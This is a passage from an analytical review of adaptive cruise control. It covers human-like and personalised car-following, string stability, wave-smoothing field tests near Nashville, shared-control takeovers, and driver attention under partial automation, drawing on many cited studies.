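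The same test can be applied to the IDM, which researchers often use to represent human drivers, by calculating how its acceleration responds to small changes in gap and speed. With the settings from the first section, its total is about 2.1 at 25 m/s and 1.4 at 15 m/s, so the simulated driver slightly damps disturbances at the higher speed and amplifies them at the lower one. Whether "human" following is stable therefore depends on the speed and on the settings a researcher chooses.

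### Production ACC also amplifies disturbances

Gunter and colleagues drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers behind a lead car for a total of more than 1,200 miles, and fitted the rule above, with an added sensing delay, to each car's behavior at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 combinations of car and setting were string unstable. Their totals on the simplified test, which omits the delay, range from about 0.3 to 0.9, so none came close to passing.

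The car in the example has a fitted delay of almost a second. With this delay, it amplifies a 36-second swing by about 28%, whereas without the delay it would amplify any swing by at most about 13%. Swings shorter than about 19 seconds still shrink with the delay. This helps to explain the seemingly contradictory finding by Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, that a 2015 electric car's ACC was string unstable and yet could damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length.

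Gunter and colleagues also put seven copies of the example car in a line behind a lead car. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and each follower braked harder than the one in front. By the last car, the 6 mph slowdown had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car. That car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its ACC, and handed control back to its driver. The fitted model predicted a slowdown of only 21 mph, so the calculations may understate how unstable the real cars are.

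That last driver had to take over because of how six other ACC cars had followed, and a more human-like controller in the last car alone might not have helped. A controller's stability can therefore affect takeovers in other cars. The same simulations suggest that the longer gap setting slows the growth in most models, though it made almost no difference in one compact SUV.

These tests did not include human drivers, and Gunter and colleagues say that commercial ACC could still amplify disturbances less than people do.

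### The evidence that people follow unstably

The best-known evidence that human driving can cause traffic waves is an experiment in which 22 people drove around a single-lane ring 230 metres long, described in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024). Small variations in speed grew from car to car until a wave of slow traffic travelled around the ring, although nothing was blocking the road.

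A ring of that size leaves about 10.5 metres of road per car, so the gaps between cars are only 5 or 6 metres. The result describes people driving slowly in dense traffic. In a later ring experiment, the researchers also told drivers to close the gap to the car ahead while driving safely, which may have encouraged them to chase it. Neither experiment shows how people drive at 90 km/h with a 40-metre gap ahead.

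### The June 2026 study of human variability

In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (June 2026), Zhou, Jin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about people. They argue that drivers steady traffic because they do not all respond in the same way, and that ACC spreads waves because it follows one rigid rule.

They use four datasets. The first comes from an experiment in Hefei, China, in which 25 people drove in single file on a straight highway. In the second, 11 drivers made a total of 109 runs on a test track behind a lead car that repeated the same speed changes. Together these two provide 2.95 million observations of one car following another. The third contains 0.77 million observations from NGSIM, a public collection of recordings from two Californian freeways. The fourth is OpenACC, a public database covering 22 production ACC systems tested in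 Europe.

The researchers first compared how spacing changes with speed under ACC and human driving. They calculated the 5th and 95th percentiles of spacing at each speed. Under ACC, both rose nearly linearly with speed, as a constant time gap would predict. For human drivers, the 5th percentile also rose roughly linearly, but the 95th rose much faster above a certain speed. That speed differed for each of the 11 drivers, ranging from about 14 to 34 km/h.

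To explain the bend, the team modelled each driver's headway as the sum of two parts. One is a bell-shaped spread around the driver's usual headway, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The other is an occasional extra margin, usually small but sometimes large, with mean τ. The headway that only 5% of observations exceed is then approximately

$$T_{0.95}\approx \mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}+3\tau$$

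If μ is 1.5 seconds, σ is 0.3 and τ is 0.5, the upper limit is about 3.1 seconds. If τ rises to 0.8, the limit rises to about 3.95, although the driver's usual headway has not changed. In the fitted model, τ falls as speed increases to 23.7 km/h and rises beyond that, which produces the bend. Zhou and colleagues think the extra space absorbs small slowdowns, so drivers do not have to pass them on.

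They then compared the Hefei drivers with a simulated line of ACC cars. For each of four runs, they kept the lead car's recorded speed and replaced the 24 drivers behind it with copies of one ACC model with parameters from Gunter's research.

| Run | | Mean speed (km/h) | Speed variation (km/h) | Typical acceleration (m/s²) | Time below 5 km/h | Fuel (litres per 100 km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
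| Stable | People | 28.1 | 5.9 | 0.33 | 0.3% | 6.1 |
| | Simulated ACC | 28.4 | 31.4 | 6.19 | 35.5% | 28.5 |
| Mild disturbance | People | 28.7 | 11.6 | 0.35 | 8.6% | 6.3 |
| | Simulated ACC | 29.6 | 35.1 | 6.69 | 40.5% | 31.1 |
| Strong disturbance | People | 44.5 | 26.8 | 0.47 | 15.2% | 7.4 |
| | Simulated ACC | 44.7 | 47.3 | 8.48 | 36.0% | 32.0 |
| Repeated stop-and-go | People | 12.9 | 7.2 | 0.31 | 10.2% | 8.2 |
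| | Simulated ACC | 13.4 | 18.5 | 3.16 | 43.8% | 22.1 |

*Results from Zhou and colleagues. Speed variation is the standard deviation, and typical acceleration is the root mean square.*

The average speeds are almost the same, but the simulated ACC cars keep stopping and starting. They use 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel, and carbon dioxide emissions rise by the same factor because the team calculated them directly from fuel use.

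The gap between people and ACC is probably much smaller on real roads. The comparison is between real drivers and simulated ACC cars, which behave in ways that real ones could not sustain. The team capped the acceleration the ACC could request at 3 m/s², yet the typical acceleration in three of the four runs is more than 6 m/s², close to an emergency stop. They attribute the excess to hard braking in the stop-and-go waves. On a road, the ACC would have switched off or the drivers would have taken over long before that.

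The simulated speeds are also a problem. Three of the four runs average less than 30 km/h, but Gunter and colleagues fitted their seven models to speed swings between 49 and 55 mph (79 to 89 km/h), and the ACC systems on four of the seven cars did not work below 40 km/h. A rule that describes a car well on a fast road may not accurately predict how any production system behaves in very slow traffic. Using 24 identical followers also makes the result extreme, because growth of 28% per car, the worst case for the car in the example, multiplies a disturbance by more than 350 over 24 cars.

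The human drivers were not always steady either. Zhou and colleagues describe their four runs as ranging from smooth driving to "strongly amplified oscillation", and in the run with the strong disturbance the followers were nearly stationary 15% of the time. The Hefei drivers damped disturbances only in some conditions, which is consistent with the IDM calculation.

The study also doesn't show that variability steadies traffic. A line of identical cars is stable if each one passes the string stability test. In the platoon described in the first section, three automated followers each cut the speed swing nearly in half. The simulated ACC cars spread waves because they responded weakly and with a delay, and cars with more varied settings but the same weak responses might do so too. The team could check this by giving the simulated ACC cars human headways, with the same variation, and seeing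 whether the waves disappear. They call the mechanism plausible and recommend copying how drivers adjust their spacing to speed, but not their inconsistency.

Even so, the study weakens the objection to human-like following, which assumes that the ACC it would replace is steadier than people. Neither the production tests nor the Hefei runs support that assumption. However, people leave extra space above 24 km/h, and if those longer gaps are how they steady traffic, a car that copies them will take up more of the lane.

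### Personalised following depends on the person

A personalised controller has a different effect on traffic for each driver it copies. Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control and Impacts on Mixed Traffic*, simulated this for two drivers. They had four recordings of each driver following another car, and used three to learn the driver's style and one to test the result. Like Zhao and colleagues, they used inverse reinforcement learning, but their version learned how much each driver disliked accelerating, departing from a preferred speed or gap, and differing in speed from the car ahead.

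The controller then chose the acceleration that best suited those dislikes over the next three seconds. It was given the leader's exact movements for that time, which a real car could get only if the leader transmitted its plans. Three simulated human drivers followed, all using the IDM with the same settings.

On a recorded commute, the average headway in the line fell from 1.68 seconds with the first driver's controller to 1.40 with the second's, and the average gap fell from 25.8 to 21.4 metres. The five cars' total fuel use rose by just under 2%, from 6.46 to 6.57 litres. On two standard American test cycles, the second driver's controller again cut the average headway by about 16%, and fuel use rose by 2.3% on one and 5.6% on the other.

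These averages understate how much the two controllers differ, because they cover four gaps and three of those belong to simulated drivers with identical settings. If those three kept about the same headway in both cases, the whole difference comes from the personalised car, whose headway must have differed by about 1.1 seconds between the two drivers. At the same speed and with 5-metre cars, about 17% more cars would pass per hour in the second case.

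Ozkan and Ma conclude that the controller based on the more aggressive driver improves traffic flow while using modestly more fuel. It does shorten the line of cars, but a shorter time gap also makes the string stability test harder to pass, and three followers are too few to show whether waves grow. Two drivers are also too few to show how drivers in general would affect traffic. The study does show that the effect of personalised following on capacity depends on whose driving it copies. Lanes will carry fewer cars if a carmaker sells it mostly to cautious drivers than if it sells it mostly to hurried ones.

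### Taking time over a cut-in

Human drivers slowly restore their usual gap after another car cuts in, a habit called relaxation that should help traffic. In the previous section's example, a car cuts in 20 metres ahead, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s. The ordinary ACC brakes to about 18 m/s, while the ACC with relaxation waits six seconds and then travels 1.25 m/s slower than the leader.

Both cars have to drop back 17.5 metres, but the relaxed car does so over about 14 seconds, which is much less disruptive. Zhong and colleagues' measure, which squares the speed lost and adds it up over time, gives about 22 for the relaxed car and about 64 for the ordinary ACC's braking phase alone. If each follower slowed 10% more than the car ahead, the car ten places back would slow to about 25 km/h behind the ordinary ACC and to about 78 km/h behind the relaxed one.

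Zhou and Laval's simulations also suggest that relaxation helps. The estimate above overstates the benefit in one respect, because cars tend to amplify long changes in speed more than brief ones, and the relaxed car's slowdown lasts longer. The benefit should remain, because that slowdown starts out less than a fifth as deep as it would without relaxation.

### Cars that smooth out waves

Some researchers have gone further and designed cars to absorb stop-and-go waves, which means following in a way that few people do. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Raphael Stern and co-workers let 22 cars on a ring form a wave, then switched one car to a controller that drove steadily. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave died out, fuel use across all the cars fell by 43%, and heavy braking fell by 98%. In one of the experiments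 a trained person did the smoothing by hand, so people can drive this way with training.

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers called the CIRCLES consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 276 roadside cameras recorded every vehicle along a 4.2-mile stretch. They put 100 cars, most of them Nissan Rogues, into the morning rush hour. Fortune (2022) reported their premise that 5% of cars acting together could be enough, but the team expected its cars to make up only 1% to 3% of traffic.

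*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the Nissans' controller. A neural network adjusted the set speed and gap setting of the car's ACC. A central server supplied target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old, so the car could start slowing before it reached a jam. In training, the network's score rose when the simulated cars behind the controlled car burned less fuel, and fell when the gap became too short or too long.

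Jang and colleagues warn against imitating human drivers in dense traffic, because human drivers contribute to the congestion there. They describe a controller that instead learned to imitate a wave-smoothing program with data on the wider traffic. Across ten simulated scenarios, the program cut energy use by 16.6%, and the controller, which could detect only the car ahead, cut it by 14.5%.

On the road, cars close behind a controlled car drove at steadier speeds and burned less fuel than cars further back. In slow traffic, the spread of speeds and accelerations was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres. The team calls these findings preliminary, and it could not know how the same traffic would have moved without its cars. Days differed too much to compare, and bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on the day the team treated as a baseline.

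Some of the difference in fuel use between cars at different distances from a controlled car may reflect where the controlled cars were in the traffic. Cars near a controlled car were also slower on average, and a slower car burns less fuel per second even if it burns no less per kilometre. The often-quoted gain of about 9% in fuel economy comes from a simulation that controlled 4% of the cars and modelled human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), using settings chosen to make their car-following unstable.

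*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest result from the road, using a single Toyota RAV4 in the third of four lanes. The car's controller aims at the average speed of the car ahead over roughly the length of a traffic wave, and slows below that only when safety requires it. As the car passed through one wave, the variance of speeds was 19.6 m²/s² among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind, which is 52% lower. The standard deviation of speeds was about 30% lower, at 3.1 m/s compared with 4.4 m/s.

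The effect faded after about 600 metres. Over the 1,000 metres behind the car, the variance was only 22% lower than in front, and over 1,400 metres it was 5% higher. If one car in 50 were controlled and each car took up 20 metres, controlled cars in the same lane would be a kilometre apart, so waves could grow back between them. The result also comes from one wave on one morning.

### Whether drivers accept the larger gaps

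A car absorbs a traffic wave by letting the gap to the car ahead grow and shrink. If the leader alternates between 8 and 12 m/s every 30 seconds and the car behind holds a steady 10 m/s, the gap grows by 60 metres and then shrinks by the same amount. The operations research society INFORMS (2023) noted that such gaps could anger other drivers or let cars cut in.

This was a practical concern in the Nashville test, but the test doesn't establish how ordinary drivers would react. An early version of the Nissans' controller opened very large gaps in simulation, and a later one stayed at the longest gap its designers allowed until they added a penalty. After feedback from drivers, the designers also limited the controller's set speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent speed. In the Toyota, a close cut-in or hard braking ahead could switch the controller off, and the driver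 then restored a suitable gap and switched it back on.

Both teams report results on speed and fuel, but not on how often drivers overrode the cars or how often other drivers cut in. Even a count of overrides would be weak evidence about private owners, because the consortium recruited and trained its drivers, gave them set routes, and had a researcher in the Toyota's passenger seat. When the Toyota's controller was off in very slow traffic, the researcher helped the driver follow its commands by hand.

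Private owners would probably intervene more. The BMW drivers near Munich pressed the accelerator because their ACC was slow to close up, and a wave-smoothing car is slow to close up by design. In Zhong and colleagues' model of distrust, a gap 60 metres longer than the driver would keep builds distrust at close to the model's maximum rate. Their training score weighs that distrust against the disturbance to traffic. A driver who overrides a wave-smoothing car closes the gap that was absorbing the wave.

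### Sharing control during the takeover

Engineers can also accept that drivers will take over and make the change of control less abrupt. In Zhong and colleagues' simulator, the car slowed sharply after the driver pressed the button, and that slowdown grew along the line behind. With shared control, the driver and the automation both influence the car for a few seconds:

$$a=(1-\lambda)\,a_{ACC}+\lambda\,a_{driver}$$

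The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during the handover. Suppose the ACC is holding a steady speed when a driver presses the button, and the driver takes two seconds to find the accelerator. With an immediate handover, the car might slow at 1 m/s² and lose 2 m/s. If λ rises evenly over five seconds, the car loses 0.4 m/s in those two seconds. If the loss of speed grows by 10% per car, the tenth car behind would slow by about 1 m/s with the gradual handover and 5 m/s with the immediate one.

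The idea is especially useful in a platoon, a line of automated cars that communicate by radio and follow one another closely. At 25 m/s, a platoon with time gaps of 0.6 seconds leaves 15 metres between cars, and a driver who takes over may want 37.5. Opening the extra 22.5 metres in five seconds means driving 4.5 m/s slower than the car ahead on average. If the automation applies relaxation and opens the gap over 20 seconds before handing over, the car needs to be only about 1.1 m/s slower.

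Blending can be dangerous when the driver has seen something the car has not. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s² one second into a five-second handover, λ is 0.2, and blending with an ACC that is holding its speed would reduce the braking to 1.2 m/s². The brake pedal therefore has to take full effect at once, which limits shared control to takeovers by button or accelerator and to gentle changes of speed.

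Shared control could soften takeovers made for any reason, including many takeovers that no change in following style would prevent. It would not make drivers want to take over less often, and a driver who pressed the button because they distrusted the car may dislike the car keeping partial control for another five seconds.

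## Fewer takeovers and the driver's supervision

Shared control makes takeovers less abrupt, while human-like following aims to make them unnecessary. This carries a risk, because a supervising driver still has to step in when the car makes a mistake. Each takeover gives the driver practice in checking the traffic and moving a foot to a pedal, and drivers who rarely do this may be slower when it matters. A familiar driving style may also lead people to overestimate what the car can handle, since a car that brakes smoothly behind every vehicle its radar detects can still fail to detect one.

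The rehearsal argument is fairly weak for car-following in everyday driving. The Porsche commuters in Schwager's study intervened about once every 100 seconds. If every intervention made from preference disappeared, the remaining 1,430 interventions would still occur about once every four minutes. The argument is stronger for long motorway drives, where the car mostly follows the vehicle ahead and a driver with a controller that suited them could have nothing to correct for a long time.

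Voluntary takeovers, such as pressing the accelerator behind a slow lorry, may also be poor practice for emergencies. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) describes takeovers that drivers choose to make as potentially smoother and only moderately demanding, whereas after a takeover request they must quickly make sense of an alert.

### What drivers do while the system is on

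There is good evidence that drivers pay less attention to the road under partial automation. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) lent Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks. The cars had ACC and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring. In the last two weeks, participants were more likely to have both hands off the wheel, or to do things like handle a phone or eat, when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

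Volvo updated the software twice during the trial, which split the participants into three groups. The first two became less attentive after two weeks with Pilot Assist, while the third was inattentive from the start. According to the fuller report, Reagan and colleagues' *Rinse and repeat* (2024), the first group spent 13.4% of its motorway time, with and without automation, on tasks needing eyes and hands, compared with 11.8% for the second and 22.6% for the third.

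The third group had the most capable steering assistance, but also the most insistent warnings to hold the wheel. Its training stressed the systems' benefits, while the other groups' training stressed the systems' limits. It also had only nine people, and much of the difference came from drivers holding a phone, which one or two heavy users could account for. The comparison therefore can't show whether better automation makes drivers less attentive.

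In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) analysed four sets of recordings from everyday driving. Drivers did other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when a Level 2 system was on than when it was available but off. Road type may explain part of the difference, because drivers tend to switch these systems on where driving is easy. Reagan and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads.

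ACC alone seems to have a smaller effect on drivers' focus. In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reported on an earlier part of the Volvo trial. After a month, drivers' focus had slipped with both ACC and Pilot Assist, but more with Pilot Assist. A human-like controller is therefore probably less worrying in a car whose driver still steers than in one that also keeps itself in the lane.

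According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, drivers responded to escalating attention reminders, but the longer they had used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again.

It is less clear whether this inattention causes more crashes. IIHS found no statistically significant reduction in insurance claims from the partial automation on BMW and Nissan cars, beyond what their other safety systems achieved. The claims data do not include whether the automation was on or what kind of road the crash happened on, so the analysis could have missed either a benefit or a harm.

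### How quickly drivers respond

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers, mostly about Level 3 systems, which let drivers do something else until the car asks them to take over. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one earlier analysis of published experiments, the average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, the average was 1.14 seconds.

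Some drivers take much longer than average, and traffic also affects the time. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

When ACC misses a stopped car, it may not warn the driver. A driver travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) who brakes at 6 m/s² needs 52 metres to stop. A response time of 1.14 seconds brings the total to about 81 metres, and one of 2.72 seconds brings it to about 120. Both response times are measured from a warning. Without one, the driver must first notice that ACC is not slowing the car, and each extra second adds 25 metres.

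Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when they have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when they have far more. Drivers may treat a very early takeover request as a false alarm.

Taking over also seems to make drivers look around more. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), participants shifted their gaze to the surroundings more often while handing over control or taking it back than while the automation was driving. This gives the rehearsal argument some support, because fewer takeovers would mean fewer of these checks. But the study doesn't show that drivers keep looking around more once the automation is back on.

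### Whether a human-like style adds to the risk

Reagan and Klauer and their colleagues compared driving with and without automation. They did not vary how human-like the automation's driving was, so their results cannot show whether a human-like style makes drivers less vigilant. Any argument that it does has to rely on trust. In Ma and Zhang's simulator study, defensive drivers trusted a car more when it matched their driving style. People who trust a system more may watch it less, but Ma and Zhang did not measure where drivers looked.

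Zhong and colleagues' own model of distrust illustrates the concern. The driver in the earlier example starts with a distrust of 5 and takes over at 55. After 20 seconds in a car that adds 0.2 every tenth of a second, distrust reaches 45. In a much more human-like car that adds 0.02, it reaches only 9. If both cars then fail to detect a slower vehicle and the addition jumps to 0.8, the driver takes over after about 1.3 seconds in the first car and about 5.8 seconds in the second. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the second car gets about 45 metres closer to the slower vehicle before the driver takes over.

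A real driver would probably react to a fast-closing gap without waiting for distrust to build up, so the example exaggerates the delay. But a model in which human-like following reduces takeovers also predicts slower responses to real failures. Zhong and colleagues' score counts the reduction in takeovers as a benefit but leaves out the slower responses.

Human-like following could also make failures easier to spot. Suppose a car is closing on a slower one at 5 m/s. If the ACC normally starts braking when the gap is 50 metres, the driver can notice a failure at 45 metres, with nine seconds left. If it normally waits until 20 metres, a failure looks like ordinary behaviour until four seconds are left. Drivers who are used to late braking may also learn not to react to approaches that would alarm them in other cars.

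Engineers could find out which effect is larger with a fairly simple experiment. Two groups would drive in a simulator for an hour, one with a human-like controller and one with an ordinary ACC, and then both systems would fail to detect a slower car. How long drivers took to brake would answer the question better than a count of takeovers. Even an hour may be too short, because the first two groups in the Volvo trial took about two weeks to become less attentive.

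Feng's 2026 synthesis of research on driver state and trust, *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, cautions that a person's stored driving preferences don't show whether that person is paying attention now. Feng also asks when personalisation reinforces a mistaken idea of what the car can do. That is especially likely after a software update, when the driving may feel the same although the car's abilities have changed.

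Drivers can also be wrong about whether the system is on. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* recounts the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's driver assistance for years. Shanahan wrongly assumed that it was engaged, bent down to pick up a phone and veered into oncoming traffic. Automation that drives exactly like its owner would give the driver one less clue about whether it is on, though nothing in the account suggests that driving style played a part in this crash.

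### Telling voluntary takeovers from mandatory ones

Zhong and colleagues answer the objection by saying that they want to prevent only unnecessary takeovers. To do that, engineers need to know which takeovers were unnecessary, and drivers' accounts show how hard that is. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, found that Tesla users switched the system off when they disliked what it was doing, thought it unsuited to the conditions or expected it to fail. Drivers who switch it off because they expect it to fail never learn whether the car would have coped.

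Some software predicts takeovers without identifying the driver's reason for them. For example, Pakdamanian, Sheng and Baee (2021) built a neural network, DeepTake, that was 96% accurate at predicting whether a driver would take over, 93% accurate at predicting how quickly, and 83% accurate at predicting how well.

Schwager's classifier comes closest to what Zhong and colleagues need, but it doesn't separate voluntary from mandatory interventions. Its score of 92.1% was for identifying the pedal presses worth learning from. Schwager's controller adjusts only the speed on open road, so the classifier groups drivers who want to follow more closely with drivers braking for a red light. It also groups drivers correcting a wrong speed limit, which is a mandatory intervention, with drivers who just want to go faster. Nothing in the car's signals distinguished these last two cases, and the annotators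 had relied on what the drivers said.

When the classifier had to choose among 29 specific reasons, its score fell to 77.7%. When the driver braked because the ACC had missed the vehicle ahead, the classifier identified the reason correctly in only 47% of cases, and it often mistook them for braking at a red light. It still put 98% of these cases in the class that the controller does not learn from, so the errors would rarely give the controller wrong training data.

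The list has no separate entry for a driver who brakes because the ACC is slow to respond to a car it has detected. This case matters most for human-like following and is the hardest to label, because nobody knows what the ACC would have done next. The classifier also made little use of the information needed to identify it. When Schwager replaced the distance to the car ahead with random values, the score fell by only about a third of a percentage point, and scrambling the relative speed lowered it even less.

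Schwager recommends adding signals about the surrounding traffic. A useful classifier for car-following would also need data on whether the car had detected the vehicle ahead and how hard it was planning to brake. The car's computer has that information, but the recordings that Wang and Zhou studied did not include it. Until someone trains a classifier on this information, removing only unnecessary takeovers is a goal for a controller rather than a demonstrated result.

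A classifier like Schwager's also classifies a takeover only after it has happened, since it works best with ten seconds of data from either side of the press. It can be used to decide what the car should learn, but not to judge during an approach whether the driver is right to worry.

### Human habits a car should not copy

People speed, follow too closely and roll through stop signs, and a controller trained on their driving will learn these habits unless its designers prevent it. Tesla deliberately allowed rolling stops in test versions of its Full Self-Driving software from late 2020. The car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had enabled the setting, the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

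After meetings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and removed the feature that let them roll through empty junctions with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Many drivers roll through empty junctions themselves, and these drivers had chosen a setting that allowed it, but that did not make the behaviour acceptable in a product. Carmakers should not expect to justify an automated behaviour on the grounds that the car's owner drives the same way.

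Personalised speed raises the same issue less visibly. The Porsche prototype could drive above the limit because its driver had done so on an earlier pass. The car could repeat that speed a week later without the driver choosing it again. A designer could cap the learned speed at the legal limit, but many of the commuters' interventions were to go faster on straight roads, so a cap would probably bring some of them back.

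ISO's ACC standard requires the shortest gap a driver can select for steady following to be at least 0.8 seconds, and at least one setting to be between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. Honda's four settings meet both requirements. A system that copied a driver who follows 0.6 seconds behind the car ahead would break the 0.8-second minimum. The minimum applies to steady following, so it does not rule out relaxation after a cut-in.

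Even a permitted gap can be too short for a driver who has to act as the backup. At 25 m/s, a 0.8-second gap is 20 metres. If the car ahead brakes to a stop and the ACC fails, a driver who brakes equally hard needs a gap that covers the distance travelled before responding. That is about 29 metres with a response time of 1.14 seconds and 68 metres with 2.72. The same driver may therefore need a longer gap while supervising than with a foot over the brake. This is a safety reason to lengthen the driver's usual gap, separate from the preference for longer gaps found in some experiments. Longer gaps also reduce lane capacity.

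### Keeping the driver involved

Another approach is to make it easy for drivers to step in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners about cooperative steering, which lets the driver adjust the car's position within the lane without switching the system off. Owners whose cars allowed this were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would drive hands-free where most people would feel nervous.

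The survey recorded what people said they would do, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways. The Volvo trial gives reason for doubt, because the software updates also let drivers steer more before lane centring switched off, yet the third group was still the least attentive. IIHS still considers the feature worth including in its ratings, *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024).

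ACC in cars like the Honda already works this way for speed: the driver can press the accelerator, and the system resumes afterwards. A carmaker that wants engaged drivers could leave this as it is and work on making the car respond smoothly when the driver releases the pedal. Accelerator presses would then be a normal part of driving with ACC, so a high count would not be a sign of failure.

Shared control can also be used outside the handover. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of dividing the steering between driver and automation, with 24 people in a simulator. In one, both turned the wheel together. In the other, the automation let go whenever the driver applied more than a small force. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Participants disliked it when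 the wheel resisted them, and the less they and the automation pushed against each other, the more they felt that the car understood them.

Participants knew that the system might fail, and it failed on every automated drive, so the experiment provides little evidence about complacency. It also covered only steering, at a fixed 50 km/h, and George and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

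A more serious problem is that drivers may brake later when they share control of braking with automation. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021), 32 people took over behind a car that braked at 9.8 m/s². Some takeovers gave the driver full control, while others split it equally between the driver and automation that reproduced an experienced driver's recorded pedal and steering inputs. With shared control, the minimum time-to-collision was longer on average, and 26 of the 32 gained more than 0.2 seconds in the urgent version. But drivers generally braked later, and several crashed in the urgent version.

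The driver who lost most from sharing control with the automation had reacted faster than when taking over alone, but the car did not slow effectively. An equal split of control could cause this, since it halves the driver's braking if the automation adds no braking. The automation copied a recording of a skilled human driver, but the recording covered steady following, which is little help when the car ahead makes an emergency stop.

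Displays leave control with the driver and show what the car is doing. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) projected information onto the road view of 48 drivers in a simulator. Some saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Each driver faced six hazards that the car failed to handle, and got no warning. Drivers with a display could spot a failure from, for example, a missing box around a pedestrian or a planned path that ran straight through one.

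The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, and the displays appeared to improve takeovers by raising that awareness. The planned path increased trust most. A display that makes people trust the car is therefore not necessarily the one that helps them catch its mistakes, and the same may be true of a driving style. Wang and colleagues divided their 48 drivers among eight combinations of display and lighting, about six in each, so the ranking of the displays is tentative.

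For car-following, the equivalent of the box is a symbol that shows which vehicle the ACC is tracking. If it appeared as soon as the car detected a slower vehicle, the driver could tell several seconds earlier whether the system was going to brake late or had not detected the vehicle at all. Drivers in the Porsche trial wanted something similar for the car's choice of speed.

The car can also ask for the driver's approval before it acts. *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of an automated car with 40 people, who approached a traffic jam in a simulator. The first version stayed behind the jam, the second suggested that the driver overtake manually, the third overtook if the driver pressed a button to approve, and the fourth overtook unless the driver objected within six seconds. Participants trusted the third version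 more than the fourth because they could check the next lane before approving. But they preferred the first two, which never changed lanes themselves, because those versions did not ask them to decide about a lane change.
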